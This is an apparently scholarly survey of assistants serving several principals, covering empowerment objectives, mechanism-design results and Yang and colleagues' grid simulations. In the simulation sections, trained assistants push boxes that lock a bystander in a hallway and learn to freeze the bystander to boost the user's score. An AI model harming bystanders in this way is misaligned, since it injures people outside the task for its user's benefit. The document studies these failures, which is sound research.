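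This fits the corridor example well, but the two definitions use different baselines. The definition of a closure compares closing with opening, whereas that of a local tradeoff compares an action with the reference policy. Suppose the reference assistant leaves the bystander locked in with 0 bits, opening the corridor gives them 2 bits, and closing it gives them 1. Closing then leaves the bystander with 1 bit less than opening would, but 1 bit more than the reference would. The proposition must also assume that the reference leaves the bystander at least as well off as opening the corridor would, and the user no better off than opening would. The corollary also double counts, because the theorem does.

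The theorem therefore adds little to the corridor example, and the evidence on how often harm occurs comes from simulations.

### Treating everybody else as one person

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes a single human. In a passage on safety risks, Myers and colleagues say one can equivalently see their method as maximising the empowerment of all outside agents, meaning everyone except the assistant. They add that the method is easy to adapt to one chosen person. If "all outside agents" meant each of them, the objective would already include bystanders, and the problem with them would disappear.

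But what the formula contains is one combined action, made up of everything that all the people do. The chain rule for mutual information shows how two people contribute to it:

I(A₁, A₂; S) = I(A₁; S) + I(A₂; S | A₁)

The left side is the group's control over the future state S. The first term on the right is how much one person's action reveals about S, and the second is how much the other person's action adds for someone who already knows the first action. The rule allows either term to be zero.

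Suppose one person can reach eight places and another is walled in. Together they have 3 + 0 = 3 bits of empowerment. Two people who can each reach two places have 1 + 1 = 2 bits. An assistant that maximises the group's total empowerment would choose the first arrangement, which leaves one person walled in.

An assistant that maximizes the group's empowerment would still handle the box better than a user-only assistant. When two people's positions don't depend on each other, the group's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options one person has times the number the other has. Moving the box aside gives 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, and pushing it into the corridor gives 4 × 2 = 8, so the assistant moves it aside. The bystander's options now count, but they have no guaranteed minimum. If another way of moving the box gave the user 13 places and left the bystander with one, the assistant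 would choose it because it gives 13 combinations instead of 12.

A group can have control that none of its members has individually. Many staircases have a lamp with a switch at each end, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. If two people each set one switch at random, you can't tell from one person's choice whether the lamp is on, so each person has 0 bits of influence over it. The two choices together determine whether it is on, so the pair has 1 bit.

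The bound that Myers and colleagues proved between empowerment and reward assumes a noisily rational person with one reward function. A household whose members want different things doesn't generally behave like such a person. Even if it did, the bound would apply to the household's reward, and one member could still end up with nothing.

Empowerment researchers had studied this structure years earlier. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined empowerment as the capacity of a channel, as if an agent's actions were messages that it sends through the world. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, extended the picture to two agents who send messages through the same world. Information theorists call this a multiple-access channel. The environment acts as a choke point, and the two agents' rates of influence,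 R₁ and R₂, have to satisfy three limits:

- R₁ ≤ I(A₁; S | A₂)
- R₂ ≤ I(A₂; S | A₁)
- R₁ + R₂ ≤ I(A₁, A₂; S)

Because of the limit on the sum, usually only one agent can reach its maximum, and the other can have only what is left. For example, suppose a gate opens only when two people push it together. If one of them always pushes, the other decides whether the gate opens and has 1 bit of control. Either person can have this 1 bit of control, but not both at once, because the gate's state, open or shut, carries at most 1 bit.

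Capdepuy and colleagues also compared agents who act independently with agents who coordinate. In the channels they sampled, coordination at most doubled total empowerment, but the increase disappears after subtracting the information in the shared plan. Agents who follow a shared plan can do more as a group without any of them having more to decide. An assistant that treats several people as one person and maximizes their empowerment can therefore count such coordination as a success.

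### Power among several agents

Stavrianos, working with Alex Turner, asked more generally whether one agent's power must come at another's expense. He defined a player's power as the best expected reward they could get by changing only their own behaviour, averaged over the goals they might have. In constant-sum games, the players' rewards always add up to the same total. He proved that the players' powers in these games add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

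In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they don't. If both always show heads, the first player already gets the point, and the second could get it by switching to tails. Each therefore has a power of 1, and their powers add up to 2 even though there is only one point to win. If both show heads or tails at random, neither can expect more than half a point, so the sum falls to 1.

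Weak players leave each other openings, which disappear as everyone improves. Stavrianos calls the general tendency power-scarcity. He suspected the opposite for players with identical rewards, that they can all have their best-case power at once, but had not proved it. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats these two kinds of game as limiting cases and proposes that power becomes scarcer as the players' goals diverge.

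The corridor example with the user and the bystander isn't a constant-sum game, because their total empowerment depends on what the assistant does. The total is 2 bits if the assistant leaves the box, 3 if it blocks the corridor and 3.58 if it moves the box aside. The theorem describes the worst case, in which the assistant has no option like moving the box aside.

Conflict can also arise between agents whose goals are merely unrelated. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) continued a series of simulations on this point. In an earlier part of the series, a simulated human and an AI moved around a grid of nine squares. The human first learned to pursue a random goal without the AI, and its behaviour then stayed fixed while the AI learned to pursue its own goal. The researchers repeated this for many goals and calculated how much each agent could expect to achieve from each of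 the 81 combinations of positions.

When the two agents always had the same goal, the combinations that were good for one were equally good for the other. When their goals were independent, the correlation between the two agents' power was about −0.5. The human had the most power when it stood in the centre and the AI was stuck in a corner. The correlation between their power stayed negative until the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. Harris and Suo call this misalignment by default.

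The agents in that experiment could pass through each other, so neither could block the other. They conflicted because their goals were unrelated and each goal assigned a random value to every combination of positions, so each agent cared where the other stood. Most people don't care much where a colleague stands in the office, so conflict may be less automatic among them. The human in the experiment also could not adapt to the AI, so the experiment is a better model of a dominant AI than of two people with ordinary assistants.

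Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv reported a more hopeful result in an older paper, *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007). They put two agents on an eight-by-eight grid and varied how bulky the agents were and how much each knew about the other's position. Each agent had more empowerment when the two could collide and also see something of each other than when they could do only one of these. Making the agents bulkier raised their empowerment up to a point, after which they got stuck. In a larger simulation with many agents, empowerment was likewise highest when the grid was moderately full.

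So two agents can both gain empowerment from each other's presence. In the first experiment, though, they affected each other only by getting in the way. The extra empowerment came from collisions whose results they could observe, and most people wouldn't count being bumped into as a gain. The increases were also tiny, at less than 0.02 bits.

### When interests need not conflict

The user and the bystander have no conflict if their actions affect separate parts of the world. For example, if each has their own gate, both can have their full 1 bit. They also have no conflict over an obstacle that blocks them both. If the box had started in a corridor that everyone uses, an assistant that moved it out of the user's way would have helped the bystander too, even with no term for the bystander in its objective.

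Sometimes the user also needs the bystander to be free. A colleague who fetches tools gives the user more options, so an assistant that trapped the colleague would lower its own score. This incentive protects people who are useful to the user better than it protects anyone else. The colleague who wanders into the doorway adds nothing to the user's options, and the assistant raises its score by removing him.

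Harm is also unnecessary when a harmless action gives the user everything. If moving the box aside had given the user all four places, a user-only objective would score it the same as pushing the box into the corridor, and the bystander's access to the corridor would depend on how the assistant breaks ties. Even a very small weight on the bystander's options would then make moving the box aside score higher. In the original example, moving the box aside loses the user a place, so the weight would have to be above about 0.42.

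People whose goals usually agree can still compete for a particular thing. Two friends building a house together in a computer game both benefit from almost everything the other does, but only one of them can mine a given block of gold. An assistant that maximises one friend's options would have a reason to reach the gold before the other friend does.

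## Theory of agents that serve several principals

An assistant that knew its user wanted the gold would still take it. An agent that knows people's goals protects everyone only if it works for everyone, or if different people's agents cooperate.

### One agent with several principals

In a standard assistance game, as *AssistanceZero* (2025) sets out, the person and the assistant try to maximise the same reward. The person gains nothing by misleading the assistant, because a misled assistant serves them worse. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round, but still has one person and one assistant who share a reward.

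In the multi-principal assistance game of Fickinger and colleagues, each of N people has a private reward function, Rᵢ for person i. The robot watches what people do and then acts to maximise some combination W(R₁, …, R_N) of their rewards. W could be the sum, or the reward of whoever is worst off. Each person still tries to maximise only their own reward, so the robot's objective no longer quite matches any one person's.

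*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) calls this change "a qualitative shift in problem formulation". The usual chat format has one role each for the system, the user and the assistant, so several people have to share the user role, with their names written into the text.

Suppose the three flatmates who share a heating assistant want 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and it sets the temperature to the average of what they ask for. If they are honest, they get 20. But the flatmate who wants 22 can ask for 28, which raises the average to 22.

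Fickinger and colleagues found the same weakness in a widely used family of methods for learning from demonstrations, which match the robot's behaviour to the average of what people demonstrate. A person can get their own way by demonstrating N times their favourite minus the sum of what everyone else demonstrates, which here is 3 × 22 − (18 + 20) = 28. The researchers also wrote a program that finds the best misleading demonstration efficiently, which suggests that such lies may not be too hard to work out in realistic environments. On a small grid, the program needed very little time.

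### Gibbard's theorem

The flatmates could solve their problem by having the agent set the temperature to the middle request instead of the average. Nobody could then bring the temperature closer to their favourite by exaggerating. This works because temperatures lie on a line and each flatmate likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite, but most decisions don't meet both conditions.

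In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about procedures that turn people's moves into one of at least three possible outcomes without using chance. If such a procedure always gives everyone a move that is best for them whatever the others do, no matter what preferences people have, then one person dictates the outcome. Every other such procedure sometimes rewards people for adjusting their moves to what they expect from others. When the moves are statements of preference, this means it sometimes rewards misreporting.

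In 1978, Gibbard extended the result to procedures that use chance. The only ones that never reward strategic behaviour are random mixtures of procedures that either have just two possible outcomes or let a single person choose. Drawing a flatmate's name from a hat and doing what that flatmate wants therefore gives nobody a reason to behave strategically, but it never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

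Gibbard's theorem covers agents that add up people's preferences. Each person has only a share of the influence on the sum, and can get more by overstating how much they care. Auction designers avoid this problem by making people pay, but Fickinger and colleagues assume that people don't pay their robot. The problem also arises when several people rate a language model's answers to train it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore defines a looser standard, under which a rater can gain at most a fixed amount ε by misreporting.

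### When lying has a price

Gibbard's theorem shows that people can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, but it assumes that the lie itself does them no harm. In the "bandit apprentice" game of Fickinger and colleagues, people first operate the robot themselves, choosing among options represented by the arms of a bandit (a slot machine). They receive the reward from whatever they pick, so picking a worse option to mislead the robot reduces their own reward at that stage. The robot sees only their picks, and afterwards it chooses for everybody.

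For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe share a cooking robot. Ana values soup at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and pasta at 0.1. Each person first picks one dish for the robot to cook just for them. The robot then cooks the most popular pick for all three, breaking ties at random. Ben picks curry and Chloe picks pasta.

| Ana picks | Value of her own meal | Expected value of a shared meal | Total with one shared meal | Total with ten shared meals |
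|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup (honest) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 3.83 |
| Curry (false) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.40 |

Ana breaks the tie in favour of curry by pretending to prefer it. She gains 0.07 per shared meal and loses 0.10 once, so she stays honest if there is one shared meal and lies if there are ten. If she had liked curry almost as much as soup, for example valuing curry at 0.45 and pasta at 0.05, she would have gained overall by lying even for one shared meal.

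Fickinger and colleagues calculated how often a person can gain by lying with three people, three options and this voting rule. They considered every way a person could divide a total value of 1 among the options. If people lose nothing by demonstrating, then for one third of these sets of values there is some situation in which the person gains by lying. If the demonstration matters to the person as much as the robot's later choice, the share falls to one ninth.

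Repetition also discourages lying. Suppose Ana demonstrates many times before a single shared meal, and the robot counts only the dish she picks most often. She then has to lie in at least half of her demonstrations to change anything. If she gives more than ten demonstrations, she loses over 0.5 by lying that often, which is more than any shared meal could be worth to her.

### Collegial mechanisms

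In a later version of the paper, Fickinger and colleagues turned this idea into a general remedy. They call a mechanism "collegial" if people obtain a large enough part of their rewards through their own work. Person i chooses a demonstration τᵢ to maximise

β × Rᵢ(τᵢ) + the expected value of Rᵢ for what the robot does

where β measures how much the direct consequences of the demonstration matter compared with the robot's behaviour. Rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M at each step. According to the paper's Proposition 2, people have no reason to lie under any mechanism if β > M. A demonstration that isn't one of the person's favourites costs them at least β, and the robot could repay them at most M.

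This argument works if the robot makes one choice. M limits the reward at each step, not the total, so a robot that acts for T steps can compensate a liar by up to T × M. With M = 1, T = 10 and β = 2, the published condition holds, but a robot could still compensate for a lie that loses the liar 2 with behaviour worth 10. The condition should be β > T × M.

When rewards needn't be whole numbers, a person may lose less reward by lying. The paper's condition then becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between a best option and the next best. For Ana, with a single shared meal, β must be above 0.5/0.1 = 5. If she valued curry at 0.499, β would have to be above 500.

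The remedy depends on people doing a lot of the work themselves, but an assistant is usually meant to relieve them of that work. β is very small if a robot watches a family cook for a week and then runs the kitchen for ten years. In the grid simulation, a strategic person had reason to be honest only when β exceeded 100.

Fickinger and colleagues give the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences for whoever writes them.

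Even honest demonstrations can mislead a robot about what is best for a group. Suppose two people value three options as follows:

| Option | First person | Second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

B has the highest total, but the first person always demonstrates A and the second always demonstrates C. A robot that chooses among the options it sees demonstrated loses 0.2 every time it acts, however long it watches. This can't happen with one person, because that person's favourite is also the best option.

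Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which the robot carries out a person's pick only if that person hasn't picked it before, so people have to move down their rankings. They prove a limit on how badly the procedure can do, but the limit loosens slightly faster than the square root of the number of options. In the example above, the robot would still choose B only about 30% of the time. The procedure gives an option one point for a first place and half a point for a second, which leaves B behind A and C, and half the time it stops early and picks at random.

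### Harsanyi's theorem and the choice of weights

Suppose the agent somehow learned everyone's values perfectly. It would still have to decide what to do when they conflict. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off. The economist John Harsanyi proved a famous theorem about such policies, which Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restate for agents with several principals. If the principals agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities:

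w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the example with options A, B and C, if the first person's weight is 1, the agent chooses A when the second person's weight is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 2, and C when it is above 2. All three choices are Pareto-optimal.

Harsanyi's theorem also allows a weight of zero, although the agent then needs to break ties in favour of the person with zero weight. An assistant that works only for its user is therefore compatible with the theorem. Pushing the box into the corridor was Pareto-optimal in terms of the two people's empowerment, because both alternatives would have left the user with fewer options.

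The agent also can't infer from people's behaviour how their utilities compare. If all of the second person's values were three times as large, that person would make the same choices, even between gambles, but an agent that adds up people's values would switch from B to C. Better goal inference doesn't help, because the behaviour contains no information about the scale.

Developers have to assume a scale for comparing different people's utilities. In the bandit apprentice game, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's values add up to the same total, which treats someone who badly needs an option like someone who mildly prefers it. Objectives that add up people's power instead of their utilities also need weights.

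### When principals disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires the principals to have the same beliefs. Critch and Russell use an example to show what goes wrong when they don't. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

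If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this, but no fixed weights can give both 27. With equal weights the robot always splits the cake, and with very unequal ones it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

Critch and Russell prove that the weights must change. The agent judges each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, and multiplies their starting weight by the probability they gave to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, observing a red cake changes the ratio to 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. Alice gets the whole cake if the ratio is above 2 to 1. After a second, independent observation of the same kind, the ratio would be 81 to 1. If the principals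 have the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights stays the same, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's.

The bet is less attractive than it looks to Alice and Bob. Whatever the colour, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas splitting the cake gives them 40 in total. They both expect to gain only because they disagree about the colour, and at least one of them must be wrong. If Bob is wrong, he gets no cake, even though he needs it as much as he did before.

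An agent of this kind can start with equal weights, know everyone's goals and still end up working almost entirely for one person. A principal whose predictions keep failing eventually fares little better than a bystander. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals would have to remain willing to honour the contract after losing their bets. They also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them, and they leave to future work the case where principals keep some control over the agent.

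### A game that both principals lose

People who can't agree on weights may prefer to have an agent each. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this arrangement. In its model, each principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. Their actions determine both their own payoffs and the principals' payoffs.

Two neighbours charge their cars from a shared supply, and each has an agent that can charge gently or at full power. The table shows how full each battery is in the morning, with the first neighbour's listed first.

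| | Second agent charges gently | Second agent uses full power |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent charges gently** | 90%, 90% | 0%, 100% |
| **First agent uses full power** | 100%, 0% | 10%, 10% |

Each agent has exactly the same goal as its principal, a full battery. Charging at full power gives the battery 100% instead of 90% if the other agent charges gently, and 10% instead of nothing if the other agent also uses full power. Both agents therefore use full power, the supply keeps cutting out, and both neighbours wake up to a battery at 10%, when they would have had 90% if both agents had charged gently.

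This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a game in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Sourbut and colleagues use one to prove that even when each principal is served perfectly, the gap between what the principals get and what they could have had can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of payoffs.

The neighbours in the charging game lose because each agent gives weight to only one neighbour's goals. Both agents already know everyone's goals, so better goal inference would not help, and no one in the game is a bystander.

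Sourbut and colleagues give a different example, in which two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road. The cars choose based on speed and congestion, but the first passenger would enjoy the sea.

| First car | Second car | Cars' scores | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Motorway | Seafront | 6 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Seafront | Motorway | 2 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
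| Seafront | Seafront | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

If each car maximises its own score, both take the motorway, and the passengers get a total of 5. If the cars cooperate, they can raise their combined score from 6 to 8 by sending either car along the seafront. But the passengers get 10 if the first car takes that route and only 6 if the second one does. In this game, if both cars correctly inferred what their passengers wanted, they could reach the best outcome without any agreement, since neither would have a reason to change its route.

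### Separate measures of alignment and cooperation

To tell such cases apart, Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each between 0 and 1.

| Measure | What it compares | Value in the charging game |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its principal's | 1 for both agents |
| Individual capability | An agent's move with its best and worst replies to the others | 1 for both agents |
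| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with those of the group | 0.22 |
| Collective capability | The agents' average payoff with their worst equilibrium and their best possible result | 0 |

The alignment measures first put all payoffs on a common scale by subtracting a central value and dividing by their overall size. Two agents with the same preferences then have the same scaled payoffs, even if one's original payoffs were ten times as large. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the agent's scaled payoffs and the principal's, so it is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.

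A collective capability of 0 means that the charging agents do no better than their worst Nash equilibrium. At 0.5, they would cover at least half the distance from 10% to 90%, so the average battery would be at least half full. The measure doesn't depend on whether they achieve this through promises, communication or an outside institution.

Similar preferences don't guarantee a good joint outcome. In a game called the Traveller's Dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for identical lost suitcases. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, but adds a small bonus for whoever made it and deducts a small penalty from the other. Each traveller wants to claim slightly less than the other, so both end up claiming the minimum. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1, but the travellers' loss approaches the full amount they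 could have had.

Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' loss, meaning the difference between the best average payoff they could have and the one they get:

loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term accounts for poor individual alignment (IA), where n is the number of principals, m̂ᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. The bracket accounts for how the agents behave towards each other. In the bracket, w* is the best average payoff the agents could reach, w₀ is the average payoff in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest average payoff they might get if they also make mistakes. CC is collective capability, and r converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder R is zero if all the agents' scales match their principals' in the same way.

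In the charging game, the agents are perfectly aligned and make no mistakes, so only the cooperation term is left. It equals (1 − 0) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8, exactly what the neighbours lose. A separate bound covers the conflict built into the game, which is the gap between the best average the players can reach and an ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome at once. In the charging game that gap is 0.1 but the bound is about 0.71, so the bounds can also be very loose.

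The problem of how to weight the principals returns in the remainder R. If every agent were perfectly aligned and capable and all of them cooperated perfectly, the result would be Pareto-optimal for the principals but might not have the highest total welfare. Suppose one agent measures its principal's comfort on a scale to 100 and another on a scale to 10. Agents that maximise their combined score will sacrifice a lot of the second principal's comfort for a little of the first's. A bystander has no agent, so the model leaves out their losses.

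Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time, kept the others at 0.9 and generated 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals' payoffs rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds became looser. These simulations test the mathematics. Unlike experiments in which language-model agents bargain, they don't show how real agents behave.

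The researchers also tried to estimate the measures by watching play in another 100 random games of each size, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. An observer has to know what an agent could have achieved to judge its capability, and can't learn this from agents that always behave the same way. Their method for estimating capability requires watching the agents both alone and together.

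### When one principal's rules depend on another's

The last difficulty is that an arrangement that works for one principal can stop working when another principal changes their own arrangement. Roberson (2026), in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, studies this in economics, starting from a 1982 example by Roger Myerson. In a version with two firms, each has a manager and an employee, and only the employee knows whether project A or project B suits the firm. The employee makes a report, and the manager applies a rule to it to choose A, B or a safe project C. The manager gets 6 from the suitable project, 5 from C and nothing from the unsuitable one.

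An employee gets 1 from the suitable project and nothing from C. What they get from the unsuitable project depends on the other firm:

| | Other firm picks A or B | Other firm picks C |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of firm 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Employee of firm 2 | 1 | 2 |

Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if employees can't gain by lying. Suppose firm 1 always follows its employee's report. If firm 2 always picks C, this rule is incentive-compatible, because the employee gets 1 whether or not they lie. But if firm 2 picks A or B even 1% of the time, lying gets the employee 1.01 on average, so the rule is no longer incentive-compatible, even though firm 1 hasn't changed it.

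The managers then chase each other in a circle:

1. Firm 2 always picks C, so firm 1 can follow its employee's reports.
2. Because firm 1 now picks A or B, firm 2's employee gains nothing by lying, and firm 2 follows reports too.
3. This gives firm 1's employee a reason to lie, so firm 1 retreats to C.
4. With firm 1 on C, firm 2's employee has a reason to lie, so firm 2 also retreats to C, and the circle starts again.

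Myerson proved that no pair of rules is stable in this example, even if the managers may use chance. Roberson showed that stable rules exist under broad conditions if every principal tolerates a small expected gain from lying. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, firm 1 can follow the report half the time and firm 2 can follow it 20% of the time, and both choose C otherwise. Each employee could then gain 0.1 by lying, and neither manager can do better within the tolerance.

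Roberson's model isn't about AI, but a company that replaces such a manager with an AI agent faces the same problem. The company could prove that people do best by reporting honestly to its agent, but the proof could stop applying when a competitor updates another agent.

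## Simulations with a user and a bystander

After starting with a different experiment, Yang and colleagues tested a goal-agnostic assistant and one that knows its user's goal in the same simulated rooms, with a bystander present. They measured what the bystander lost with each assistant.

In a one-page conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) pointed out that people who look after someone often want to protect that person's general independence, not just finish a particular task. A care robot could do the same by maximising the person's empowerment. But relatives and other carers use the same rooms, and the researchers found that helping one person this way could disempower others.

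The full paper, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner's *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), followed in November. It introduced Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. A later revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a fourth author, reports different experiments and counts harm differently.

| | November 2025 version | Current version |
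|---|---|---|
| Layouts | Four hand-designed grids, and 110 goal placements on one of them | 400 random 5-by-5 layouts |
| Assistant's objective | Four measures of the user's empowerment or choice | The user's empowerment, or goal inference |
| User and bystander | Learn by trial and error, then stop learning | Follow a path-planning program |
| The bystander counts as disempowered if | their empowerment falls during training and the user's rises | their empowerment is lower than with a random assistant |

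### How the simulator works

Each grid contains walls and movable boxes, and nobody can walk through a box. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square and get 1 point for reaching it, after which a new goal appears on another open square. Neither person's points depend on the other's.

The researchers gave the assistant one of four sets of abilities. In two of them, it has a body and moves around the grid, and it can push and pull the boxes next to it in one but only push them in the other. In the remaining two, it has no body and can move any box on the grid to a neighbouring open square. One of these bodiless assistants can also freeze the bystander.

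In the November version, the user and the bystander first learned to reach their goals while the assistant acted at random, so that neither person would learn to expect help or obstruction from it. The researchers then stopped the two people's learning and trained the assistant, which could not see anyone's goal. Its reward came from one of the four measures of the user's empowerment or choice.

### What happened in the hand-designed grids

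In the first grid, the user starts trapped in a corner, and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. An assistant that could push and pull learned to push a box to the right, which gave the user more room but shut the bystander in. It never pulled the box back, although it could have.

According to Yang and colleagues, the assistant didn't need to push the box, because stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In theory, an assistant that is indifferent between a harmful and a harmless action should choose the harmful one only some of the time. But the bystander lost empowerment under all four objectives, so something probably made the assistant favor pushing the box. Perhaps moving the box slightly raised the estimate of the user's empowerment, or perhaps the assistant happened to find that solution early in training and had no reason to look for another.

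Yang and colleagues attribute the abandoned box to the assistant not knowing either person's goals. This explanation seems incomplete. An assistant that knew where the bystander wanted to go would still have had no reason to pull the box back, because its score didn't include the bystander.

In the second grid, the assistant could only push, so some of its moves were permanent. The user gained less than in the first grid, but the bystander lost about as much. Developers often try to make a system safer by limiting what it can do, but this limit barely reduced the harm to the bystander.

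The bystander also lost empowerment in the third grid, where the assistant had no body and could move boxes from a distance. The assistant's body might have caused the harm in the first two grids by getting in the way, but here only the boxes could have done so.

The assistant in the fourth grid could also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it did so more often as training went on. The more often it froze the bystander, the more empowerment the user had and the less the bystander had. As in the example of the colleague confined to a desk, the assistant learned to do this only because it improved the user's score. Nobody had rewarded it for stopping the bystander.

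These four grids show that the harm can occur in practice, with ordinary training methods and two people whose interests are independent. But the researchers designed the grids to produce the harm, so the results don't indicate how common it is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the harm requires a bottleneck such as the hallway, and that they trapped the user in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible.

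### One hallway and 110 goal placements

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the result depended on where people were going. They kept the walls, boxes and starting positions of the first grid, and tried 110 arrangements of the goals and a key. The assistant that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these arrangements, or 96%.

In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the simulator's rules kept the assistant from pushing the box. The bystander could still get out because of that rule, not because the assistant behaved better.

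The researchers counted a placement as disempowering if the user's average empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five and the last five rounds of training. They set no minimum for either change. If training had no real effect on the bystander, random variation would still lower the bystander's empowerment about half the time, so at most about 55 of the 110 placements would count as disempowering. The actual count was 106, which is far too high to be noise.

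The 106 cases are not separate confirmations, however, because the assistant faced nearly the same problem all 110 times, in the same hallway, and nearly always solved it the same way. It couldn't see the goals, and the researchers estimated empowerment as if people moved at random, so the goals barely entered its objective. Moving the goals mostly changed where the two people walked.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from spatial constraints that the assistant can manipulate, not from a conflict between the people's goals. The results support this, since the harm persisted when the user and the bystander had different goals. But the results come from a single map with a bottleneck, so they can't show how often other maps would give the same result.

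### Random layouts and an assistant that knows the goal

The current version deals with both weaknesses. The researchers generated 400 layouts at random instead of designing them, and they added an assistant that works towards the user's goal.

They call this second objective goal inference, but the assistant doesn't have to infer anything, because they let it see the user's goal. This makes the comparison cleaner, because an assistant that had to infer the goal would sometimes guess wrong, as on Du and colleagues' grid, and it would then be hard to tell whether the bystander lost out because of the wrong guess or the objective.

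The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| Assistant's abilities | Maximises the user's empowerment | Knows the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Moves around, pushes and pulls boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Moves around, only pushes boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Moves any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

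The 96% of goal placements in the November version was for an assistant that maximised empowerment in one hallway, and is unrelated to the 96% in the bottom row. On random layouts, the assistants that move around and maximise empowerment disempowered the bystander only 43 to 56% of the time.

The assistant that knew the goal harmed the bystander more often in every row, but the difference is clear only for assistants that act from a distance. A chi-square test measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if both objectives caused harm equally often, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For the assistants that act from a distance, the values are about 15 and 100 if each percentage is based on 100 layouts, and four times as high if it is based on 400. For the two assistants that move around, the values are only about 2.9 and 2.1 even with 400 layouts, so the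 two objectives may not differ at all in how often these assistants cause harm.

This test treats the two columns as separate samples. Both kinds of assistant can work in the same layouts, so comparing them layout by layout might reveal smaller differences.

Among the assistants that maximised empowerment, the more capable ones, which could move any box, harmed the bystander less often than those that could move only the boxes next to them. Yang and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant could help its user and do less damage. But the assistants that could move any box also had no body to get in anyone's way, which could matter a lot in a grid of 25 squares.

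### What the percentages count

Yang and colleagues define disempowerment as any drop in the bystander's empowerment, and they state no margin for the table. A bystander who loses a hundredth of a bit therefore counts the same as one who is permanently locked in.

The lack of a margin also makes the percentages hard to interpret, because empowerment in these simulations is estimated from randomly sampled futures. If an assistant had no effect on the bystander, the bystander's estimated empowerment would still differ slightly from the estimate with the random assistant, and it would be lower about half the time. The table would then show a rate of about 50% for that assistant.

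One can partly correct for this. Let h be the share of layouts in which the assistant really harms the bystander, and b the share in which it really benefits them. In the remaining layouts it has no effect, and noise produces an apparent drop in half of them. If noise never hides a real effect, the rate in the table is

rate = h + (1 − h − b) / 2

Rearranging gives h − b = 2 × rate − 1. So the table can't tell us how often the bystander really loses, but it does tell us by how much real losses outnumber real gains. In percentage points:

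| Assistant's abilities | Maximises the user's empowerment | Knows the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Moves around, pushes and pulls boxes | −14 | −2 |
| Moves around, only pushes boxes | +12 | +22 |
| Moves any box from a distance | −38 | +16 |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | −46 | +92 |

A negative number means the bystander gained more often than they lost. Chance could easily move a figure based on 400 layouts by about 10 points in either direction, and one based on 100 layouts by about 20.

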